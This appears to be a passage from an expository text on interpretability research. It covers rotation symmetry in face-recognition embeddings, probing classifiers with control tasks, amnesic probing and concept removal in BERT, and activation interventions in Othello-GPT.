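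EMPATH's hidden units were nonlinear, with an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. This curve breaks the symmetry because rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. The function tanh has this shape and can serve as an example. For the face with both glasses and a beard, tanh turns totals of 1 and 1 into 0.76 and 0.76, and rotating these gives 0 and 1.08. Rotating first gives totals of 0 and 1.41, which tanh turns into 0 and 0.89. The output layer can no longer undo the rotation exactly. The difference is much smaller when the totals are small, because the middle of the curve is almost straight. With totals a tenth as large, the second value is 0.1410 if the curve is applied first and 0.1405 if the rotation is.

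How far the symmetry breaks therefore depends on how strongly the inputs drive the units. Cottrell and Metcalfe used a very low learning rate for the hidden layer, because a higher one pushed most units fully on or fully off. The low rate probably kept many units nearer the straight part of the curve. They also cite an earlier analysis of such compression networks, in which the hidden units covered the same directions as the principal components of the images, apart from some noise that the nonlinearity added to one component. Units that are often fully on or off, or that turn negative totals into zero, break the symmetry much more, which gives researchers who label single neurons in image models some reason to look at units rather than arbitrary directions. But a unit that matters to the training procedure may still not match any human concept.

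### The same faces on different axes

Modern face recognition networks produce a list of numbers, often 512, for each photograph, called an embedding or template. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a program computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and accepts the pair if the cosine exceeds a threshold. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every angle between them unchanged. The rotation argument therefore applies exactly to the last layer if that layer is linear.

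Separately trained networks behave as the argument predicts. Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained ten copies of one network with the same data and settings. The copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 97.49 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.04. But embeddings of two photographs of the same person, each produced by a different copy, were typically less similar than embeddings of two strangers produced by a single copy.

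McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) showed in *Canonical Face Embeddings* that much of this incompatibility comes from the axes. They compared ten networks that differed in design, training pictures or training objective. At a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of non-matching pairs, the networks on their own recognised 96 per cent of matching pairs. When they rotated one network's embeddings to fit another's and compared across the two, the figure was still 91 per cent. Allowing stretching as well as rotation raised it to 95 per cent.

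Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, fitted a rotation, possibly with a reflection, between the embeddings of two widely used networks, ArcFace and AdaFace. They first subtracted each network's average embedding, and they tested the rotation on people they had not used to fit it. On one large collection, searching AdaFace's embeddings with one from ArcFace found the right person 0.03 per cent of the time before the rotation and 99.96 per cent afterwards. A stricter test compared pairs of photographs and accepted 1 per cent of pairs showing different people. It correctly matched 89 per cent of same-person pairs on the same collection and 68 per cent on another.

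The two lines of research lead to different conclusions about security. Bhatta and colleagues propose switching to another copy of the network if someone steals a template, to make the stolen template useless. But a thief who has both networks' embeddings for the same few hundred photographs can often calculate the rotation between them. McNeely-White and colleagues did something similar when they matched faces they had never seen between two networks they had no access to.

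Alain and Bengio's point that corresponding units may have different roles therefore holds even for networks that have learned almost the same thing about faces. What the networks have learned is not identical, though, since the rotation loses some accuracy.

### What remains besides identity

In *Classifying Faces by Race and Sex Using an Autoassociative Memory* (1991), O'Toole, Abdi and Deffenbacher used a memory trained to recognise faces to classify them by race and sex. O'Toole and other colleagues later asked the same kind of question about deep networks. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), Hill, Parde and colleagues examined a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people, labelled only by identity. They tested it on 1,400 artificial pictures made from laser scans of 140 heads, each shown from five angles and in two kinds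 of light. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues used a network of the same design and 22,248 ordinary photographs of 3,531 people.

Both groups trained simple linear readouts on the 512 numbers of the embedding.

| Property | Hill and colleagues | Parde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.2 per cent correct | 91.1 per cent correct |
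| Lighting | 95.2 per cent correct | – |
| Viewpoint | 6.3 degrees off on average | within 7.35 degrees |

These results are far better than guessing. Half the heads in the laser-scan pictures were female, so guessing gender would have been right about half the time, and always answering "30 degrees" would have been wrong by 17 degrees on average. Parde and colleagues also tested their gender readout on people it had not been trained on, so it could not have relied on recognising individuals, as EMPATH could have.

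Parde and colleagues then measured how much of each unit's variation each property explains. On average, identity explained 69.1 per cent, gender 0.45 per cent and viewpoint 0.20 per cent. The identity figure is somewhat inflated, because with only about six photographs per person, grouping random numbers by person would explain about 16 per cent of their variation. It also includes the effect of gender, since each person has only one. Even so, identity clearly has the largest effect in every unit.

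Very few units are enough to recover identity. The researchers measured this as the chance that two photographs of one person get a higher similarity score than two of different people, where 0.5 is guessing. The result was close to 1 with all 512 units, and 0.95, 0.80 and 0.72 with random selections of 16, 4 and 2 units. Recovering gender took more units. Recovering viewpoint took nearly half of the 512, and with 32 it was no better than guessing. A likely reason is that a readout for viewpoint has to cancel out the much larger effect of identity, which takes many units with different mixtures of the two.

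Each of these units mixed identity, gender and viewpoint, though anyone who examined them one at a time would conclude that they respond to identity and ignore viewpoint. The principal components separated the three more clearly. Identity was strongest in roughly the first 150 components, gender mainly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Parde and colleagues conclude that, for the computation, "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other", which is the rotation argument again.

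As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the values within each unit, which showed that the readouts did not succeed by chance. They do not report the same readouts for an untrained network. Lighting and viewpoint affect almost every pixel in a photograph, so an untrained network would probably preserve a good deal of information about both. The surprising result is that training a network to recognise identity does not remove this information.

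*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports that hair colour, image contrast and other properties affect how embeddings are arranged in networks trained only with identity labels, and that the networks ignore some properties more than others. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) describes a similar effect in networks that identify people by their bodies. Gender and camera angle could be decoded from these networks, and stronger networks seemed to retain more such information than weaker ones.

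### Whether the recogniser uses it

Unlike the toy network with its unused lighting unit, an embedding has no number that the recogniser ignores, because the cosine takes all 512 into account. For two embeddings u and v of length 1,

cos(u, v) = 1 − ½‖u − v‖²

so a difference of size d along any direction lowers the similarity by d²/2. If a change of lighting moves an embedding by 0.2 along some direction, the similarity to the original picture falls by 0.02. A property that varies little therefore has an effect, but a small one.

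Hill and colleagues found that two pictures of the same head were more similar when the viewpoint and lighting matched, and these conditions showed up as separate peaks in the distribution of similarity scores. They also altered the heads, exaggerating what was distinctive about each face or moving it towards the average. As faces approached the average, viewpoint and lighting also began to affect the similarity between different people. For normal faces, identity mattered far more than viewpoint or lighting.

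The lighting of a photograph affects what the recogniser does, but it may not act through the direction that the readout found. A spotlight can also hide part of a face and so change the directions that carry identity. Subtracting the lighting direction from every embedding and checking whether the peaks disappear would distinguish between these two explanations. The effect is also unwanted, because lighting carries no information about who someone is. A difference along the gender direction, however, helps the network tell people apart, since a photograph of a man and one of a woman never show the same person. Removing that direction and counting how often the network then matches a man's photograph to a woman's would show how much it helps.

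Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, did intervene on embeddings. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of four face networks, which gave a list of 8,192 features for each. To find a feature for baldness, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to collect pictures that fitted phrases such as "hairless head" and pictures that fitted "thick hair". They then chose a feature that was active much more often for the bald faces. The change to an embedding x was

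x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

where d is the feature's direction, with length 1, and α is the strength of the change. A separate decoder turned the result back into a picture. With α = 0.4, the faces looked clearly balder, and CLIP's score for baldness rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network.

Todorov and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of strangers, then changed one photograph in each matching pair with α = 1. This hardly affected recognition. Even the most harmful direction raised the share of matching pairs rejected by at most 0.50 percentage points, from a starting level of between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent. The result does not show that the networks ignore baldness, because the test covered all 8,192 directions, including any that carry identity, and none of them did much harm.

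This follows from the formula. If d is at right angles to both embeddings in a pair, a change with α = 1 divides their similarity by √2, so 0.60 becomes 0.42. Most matching pairs in an easy test can lose that much and still pass the threshold. The result shows that recognition is robust to a change in any single direction, much as networks related to NETtalk with many hidden units kept working after the loss of any one unit. The balder pictures show that the decoder uses the direction, but the decoder is separate from the recogniser, and researchers had trained it to draw whatever it could extract from the embedding.

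Retraining offers another kind of evidence. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports that face networks trained to discard properties unrelated to identity recognised people better than networks that learned identity and useful facial properties without being forced to discard anything. The paper suggests that such a gain points to shortcuts, where a network relies on something that happens to go with a person in the training pictures. If someone wears a hat in every photograph, for example, the hat helps during training and misleads later. This is closer to evidence that the network uses a property, because it measures how well the network recognises people. But retraining changes the whole network, so the gain could also come from removing irrelevant variation that never served as a shortcut.

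### Names from another model

An embedding contains no words, and until recently researchers who wanted to describe one had to train a probe for each property. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) use a single table of weights to convert face embeddings into the embeddings that CLIP produces for pictures. They calculate the weights from photographs processed by both models, without using any labels. CLIP can then compare the converted embedding with any text.

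Using photographs of 500 celebrities, they fitted the conversion on 350 people and tested it on the other 150. CLIP picked the right name out of 500 for 63.0 per cent of the photographs when it used converted embeddings from the best face network, and for 88.7 per cent when it received the photographs directly. A random table of weights gave 0.1 per cent. Searches for descriptions such as "a photo of a man" or "an old person" worked almost as well with converted embeddings as with CLIP's own.

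As Rubab and colleagues stress, the conversion cannot add information about a person, so whatever distinguishes the faces must already be in the embeddings. But the names and descriptions come from CLIP. In another collection, the success rate rose from 11.6 per cent for people with one photograph to 95.2 per cent for people with more than fifty. The number of photographs is a rough measure of how often a person appears on the web. Fame played no part in the face network's training, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures, in which famous people's names appear often.

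The random table is a baseline for the conversion, not for the face network. An untrained face network with a properly fitted conversion would be a harder test. That network would probably fail at names, but it might do fairly well on descriptions such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", because glasses are visible in the picture regardless of what the network has learned about faces.

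## Looking for grammar in language models with probes

Elman grouped hidden states first and named the groups "nouns" and "verbs" afterwards, whereas an interpreter using a probe starts with the names. Linguists have marked the part of speech of every word in large collections of text, and the interpreter trains the probe to predict these tags from a network's activation vectors. By the late 2010s this had become a standard way of looking for grammar in language models, and researchers had begun to argue about what a successful probe proves.

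### From word vectors to BERT

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties from static word vectors. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied the idea to the hidden states of a translation network. The three researchers wanted to find out how much grammar the network had learned by itself, since some older translation systems had grammar built in.

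In the same year, Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers, which they called probes, to the layers of image networks. In a network with 50 layers, a probe on an early layer misclassified 94 per cent of pictures and one near the output only 31 per cent, and the error fell at almost every step in between. The later probes did better even though later layers can't contain information about the picture that the earlier layers lacked. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how convenient the form of the information is, as well as on how much there is.

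BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to locate several kinds of linguistic information in its layers. They found parts of speech in the earliest layers, followed by sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Traditional language software worked through these steps in the same order. Tenney and colleagues concluded that particular regions of BERT were responsible for each step, which is a claim about how the network works as well as what a probe can read.

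### A random label for every word

A hidden state for a word usually reveals which word it is. A probe with enough weights could therefore memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner without getting any grammar from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their control task keeps the sentences and the 45 possible tags, but gives each distinct word one tag at random. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the text counts as an adverb. Knowing English doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to learn the tags word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define

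selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

They tested several probes on the first context layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (per cent) | Random tags (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with only 10 intermediate values | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
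| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units score almost the same on the real tags, 97.2 and 97.3. On nonsense tags, the linear probe scores 71.2, which is 26.0 points lower, while the larger probe scores 92.8, only 4.5 points lower. Since the larger probe does almost as well on nonsense tags, its success with real ones is weak evidence about ELMo.

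The number of weights only partly explains how accurately a probe learns random tags. Both small probes in the table reduce ELMo's 1,024 values to ten and compute 45 scores from those. Leaving aside constants, each has 1,024 × 10 + 10 × 45 = 10,690 weights. The only difference is that the probe with hidden units changes any negative values among the ten to zero, which raises accuracy on random tags from 64.0 to 80.6 per cent.

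A powerful probe can also create its own category. The larger probe often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of a proper noun and of a plural ending. They prefer to think of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's abilities as well as on the representations it is given.

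They also compared ELMo with a network that used the trained ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in its context layers. The table gives the results for linear probes.

| Layer | Real tags (per cent) | Random tags (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second context layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

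The random tags show that individual words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something else. Accuracy alone misses this and makes the layer look as if it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Yet even the untrained layers have a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network's states genuinely encode a property. The survey is right that memorised words alone would not produce high selectivity, but a layer can have it without being trained. The word vectors, which ELMo builds from spelling, can contribute a good deal, because an ending such as "-ly" is a clue to a real tag but not to a random one.

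### Arguments about the control

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for giving each word a single fixed tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it can't show how well a probe might learn a rule that depends on context. Belinkov reports that the same paper recommends using the most powerful probe available, to get the best estimate of the information in a hidden state. That makes sense if the amount of information is what matters. But by Alain and Bengio's argument, no layer can contain more information about the parts of speech than the sentence itself, so the amount alone can't show what the network has contributed.

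*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how easily a probe can extract the tags. Suppose a sender must transmit the tags to someone who already has the activation vectors. If a simple rule predicts the tags from the vectors, the sender can transmit the rule and a few corrections. Random tags need a much longer message because each one must be sent separately. With 45 equally likely tags, each takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits, so 10,000 words need about 55,000 bits. The message length reflects both the probe's complexity and its errors. According to the paper, this measure works without the careful tuning that accuracy requires, even for a type of probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

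*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. It used a prompt to obtain tags from a language model, rather than training a separate classifier, and reached 74.48 per cent on the random tags, compared with 94.28 per cent on the real ones. This method had the lowest selectivity of those compared, although another test in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. If a network makes each word easy to identify, even a simple probe can learn random tags, so low selectivity may reflect the network as much as the probe.

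Researchers still use such controls, adapted to the shortcuts their data allow. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B after rewriting its activation vectors with a sparse autoencoder. They used random tags for each word as a control and concluded that memorising words could not explain their probes' success. The parts of speech corresponded to groups of the autoencoder's features rather than to single features.

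*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will correct a direct answer when researchers copy them in. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising only a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

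### Properties that the task does not need

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network has any use for what the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks only on past-tense sentences, so the networks had no use for tense, yet probes recovered it. They also trained the same kinds of network on equally many sentences in mixed tenses. For one design, the probe was 82.9 per cent accurate on the network trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent accurate on the one trained only on the past tense. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probe can't have identified tense by memorising verbs, because the verbs in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences.

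Much of this information came from the word vectors, so Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task without them. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about the c, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information simply because nothing forces the network to discard it.

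### Removing parts of speech from BERT

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the output gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, using a removal method some of them had published earlier.

The method starts from a linear probe. For two classes, such a probe has a direction w in the space of activation vectors, and apart from a constant, its score depends only on how far a vector h extends along w. If w has length 1, the removal is

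h′ = h − (w·h)w

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector is at right angles to w, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The same operation projects every point onto the line through the origin at right angles to w. All points on that line get the same score, so the probe can no longer separate them. With hundreds of units, the line becomes a space with one dimension fewer than the original.

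Another probe may still find the property along a different direction in that space. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a new probe on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The paper tests the method on word vectors with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in detecting this bias fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a nonlinear one still reached 85.0 per cent, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find.

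Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer and had it predict words from the result. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
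| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy far more than removing random directions. In a related test, accuracy fell most for particles, conjunctions and determiners, and much less for nouns and verbs. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although a probe could read the boundaries fairly well.

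Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property. But six is a small sample, and the method removed very different numbers of directions for different properties. BERT's layers have only 768 units, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing.

Accuracy was as high as 94 per cent because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for random directions. Removing it from middle layers had a larger effect. The evidence therefore suggests that BERT makes little use of phrase boundaries in its last layer, though it may use them in earlier ones.

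The experiments also cast doubt on the order of steps that Tenney and colleagues found. When the words were visible, removing information about the 12 parts of speech had the largest effect in layer 11 of 12, a drop of about 41 points, even though a probe could read the parts of speech in every layer. Tenney and colleagues studied a larger version of BERT, so the results are not strictly comparable.

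### What else the removal takes away

Removing the property can also destroy information unrelated to it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use other, correlated information even when the property's own units would be enough for perfect accuracy.

For example, an invented network with two hidden units, t and s, classifies verbs as singular or plural. Unit t is positive for the past tense and negative for the present. Unit s is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the output depends only on s.

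| Verb | t and s before removal | t and s after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Past, singular | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Past, plural | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Present, singular | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Present, plural | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The sign of t gives the tense perfectly. But a common training method for probes places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. A boundary based on t alone comes within a distance of 1 of two verbs, while one that weights t and s equally stays √2 ≈ 1.41 away from all four, so training produces equal weights.

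Removing that direction gives the last column of the table. For two of the four verbs, s is now 0 and the network can only guess, so its average accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network uses tense. Another round of removal would leave only zeros.

As a second control for such cases, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the network, retrained the output layer and checked whether the predictions recovered. The predictions recovered for the 12 parts of speech, but in the invented network this control fails too. If the experimenter supplies the tense as 1 for past and −1 for present, the retrained output can compute the supplied value minus t, which gives the right sign for all four verbs. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that recovery does not rule out the loss of unrelated information.

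On real data, Kumar and colleagues found that the more strongly a removed property correlated with a network's main task, the worse the network did on that task, until it was only guessing.

Mean projection avoids the problem in the example by removing the direction of the difference between the two tenses' average vectors. The average past-tense vector is (2, 0) and the average present-tense vector is (−2, 0), so the difference lies entirely along t, and removing it leaves s intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which uses the name mean projection for this method, reports that one step of it hides gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of the older method, and disturbs the other relations between words less.

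*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly, which was 94.1 before either method was applied.

| Property | Repeated removal | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
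| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With repeated removal, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so we can't tell from those cases what BERT uses. Mean projection removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing each property then did much more damage than removing random directions. This is fairly good evidence that BERT's last layer uses parts of speech to predict words. But the effect is smaller than it first seemed. Removing the 12 tags caused a drop of 7 points instead of 21, and only 4 with LEACE, a third method, which provably removes all linear information about a property.

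Mean projection can damage features it isn't meant to remove. If most past-tense verbs in the example were singular, the two averages would also differ in s, and removing the difference would damage s. In real text, parts of speech correlate with many other things that help predict a word, so some of the remaining effect may come from those.

### Observer models

All these experiments use one model to read another network. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) bases a definition of meaning on this arrangement, calling the network under study the object model and the model that reads it the observer model. A group of units denotes a property if an observer model trained on those units' activations predicts the property with a score above some threshold. This definition makes an external interpreter part of what it means for a unit to stand for something.

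Allen's object model had three hidden layers of 128 units and learned to predict which piece the player would move in positions from expert chess games. It was right for 37 per cent of new positions. Observer models then had to predict facts about the position, such as whether White was ahead in material (the total value of the pieces) or in check. Allen rated them by their F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. A linear observer scored 0.86 for material, and so did an observer that received only a single unit. Allen concluded that individual units can denote material advantage.

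A simple baseline undermines this. White was ahead in 76 per cent of the positions, so an observer that always answers "yes" gets

F1 = 2 × 0.76 / (0.76 + 1) ≈ 0.86

without reading any unit. By the definition, even a unit that never changes would then denote material advantage at any threshold below this score. For check, which occurred in 4.7 per cent of positions, always answering "yes" gives 0.09, which is also what the linear observer scored. More complex observers did somewhat better. They were right about material for 81 per cent of positions, compared with 76 per cent for always answering "yes".

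The difference in material would have been easier to read from the board itself. The object model's input records each kind of piece separately, with 1 for a white piece and −1 for a black one. A linear observer of the input could always calculate the exact difference by multiplying each entry by the value of the piece and adding up the results.

Allen also suggests using observer models to check a network that screens loan applications. If an observer can predict an applicant's gender from the network's activations, Allen infers that the network has learned to discriminate through other information that reveals gender. But experiments by Ravichander and colleagues show that a network can retain information that plays no part in its decisions, so this conclusion doesn't follow.

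### Separate definitions for encoding, decoding and use

Two papers from November 2026 try to prevent such inferences. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* gives each term in its title its own mathematical definition. Let M be a property of the input, φ the internal state and f the network's output.

- φ encodes M if the two share more than some small amount of information, whether or not anyone can extract it.
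- A chosen family of readouts, such as all linear probes, decodes M if at least one of them predicts M from φ with an error below a chosen limit.
- f uses M if setting M to two different values, m₁ and m₂, can lead to different output probabilities: P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂)).

The paper's proof that encoding doesn't imply decodability uses the state that stores only the square of a number, φ = M². Suppose M follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Any readout R has to give the same answer for M and −M, so the average of R × M is zero. The average squared error is then

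E[(R − M)²] = E[R²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

and no readout does better than always answering 0. To prove that decodability doesn't imply use, the paper takes a state much like that of the toy network with the unused lighting value: φ = (M, Z), where M and Z are independent and the output depends only on the sign of Z.

In this definition of use, M is a property of the world, not the part of the hidden state that a probe reads. A network could therefore use tense in this sense through one direction while a probe reads tense from another direction that has no effect. To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the internal state itself.

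The paper applies its definitions to video clips of drones, where a classifier has to recognise what a drone is about to do. It tests whether the classifier relies on how fast the drone approaches or recedes. A readout's predictions correlated only 0.08 with this speed, but the 176 clips came from just 22 flight programs, so the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. The researchers also planted an artificial signal in the internal state that correlated up to 0.79 with the speed. The readout missed this signal because the readout first reduced the state to two principal components, which did not include it. A probe may therefore find nothing because it is the wrong probe or because it had too few examples.

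One simple classifier scored 0.943 on familiar flight programs and 0.408 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that it had memorised the programs. The paper reports no intervention on speed, so by its own definition of use, it can't establish whether any of the classifiers use speed.

Hu and colleagues argue for a set of principles, without offering a proof or new experiment. One is that researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as a single unit, a direction or a whole layer, as a hypothesis. Another is that they should distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses. Their example is human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise it.

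Hu and colleagues also recommend combining interventions. When experimenters briefly silenced one side of a region that prepares movements in mice, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could evidently restore the other, and silencing only one would not have revealed this. BERT shows a similar recovery when the words are visible. After Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of its first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. If word prediction hardly suffers after an early removal, BERT may still be using parts of speech that its later layers have restored.

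## Othello-GPT, a model trained on board-game moves

When researchers removed part-of-speech information from BERT, it was hard to tell exactly what else BERT had lost. The effects of a change are easier to check with board games, because a list of moves determines exactly one board position and the rules determine which moves can follow. Researchers who change a network's internal record of the board can therefore work out in advance how its predictions should change. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

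### A network that never saw a board

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of eight rows, A to H, and eight columns, 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may no longer have the colour of the player who placed it.

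Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and a game is a sequence of these words. The input does not include the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.

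On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the activation vector whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates as percentages.

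| Layer | Linear, untrained model | Linear, trained model | Nonlinear, untrained model | Nonlinear, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The probes did fairly well even on the untrained model, because random weights preserve some information about which moves have occurred, and a square is occupied once someone has played there. The nonlinear probe hardly beat the linear one on the untrained model, so it was not working out much of the rest of the board from the moves by itself, which is the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Most of its success on the trained model must therefore come from what the model had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

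### Changing the board inside the network

The next experiment tested whether the model uses this information. Suppose Black has opened with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and can legally play C4, C6 or E6. The intervention has five steps.

1. The researchers give the model the list of moves and let the probe read the board from the activation vector for the latest move.
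2. They choose one square and a new state for it, for example D5 white instead of black.
3. They adjust the activation vector in small steps until the probe reads the changed board.
4. They let the model compute its next layer, adjust the result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. They compare the model's predictions with the moves that are legal on the changed board.

Each adjustment in the third step has the form

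x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the changed board, and α sets the size of the step. This is the method that normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activation vector changes.

The fourth step is necessary because later layers also use the activation vectors for earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first adjustment restored the disc's old colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the adjustment in later layers.

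With D5 white, White's legal moves are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. B5, D3 and F5 are newly legal, and C6 is no longer legal. No real game can reach this board, because opening with C5 always turns D5 black, so the model cannot have memorised which moves follow from it.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that can occur in play and another 1,000 on boards that cannot. If N moves were legal on the changed board, they took the model's N highest-ranked squares and counted as errors both the illegal squares among them and the legal squares that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors on possible boards, compared with 2.68 when they scored the original predictions against the changed board. On impossible boards, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The best results came from starting the adjustments at the fourth layer.

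This is much stronger evidence of use than the removal experiments on BERT provide. Removing information from BERT only made its predictions worse, whereas Othello-GPT's predictions changed to a particular new set of moves that could be worked out in advance from the rules of Othello.

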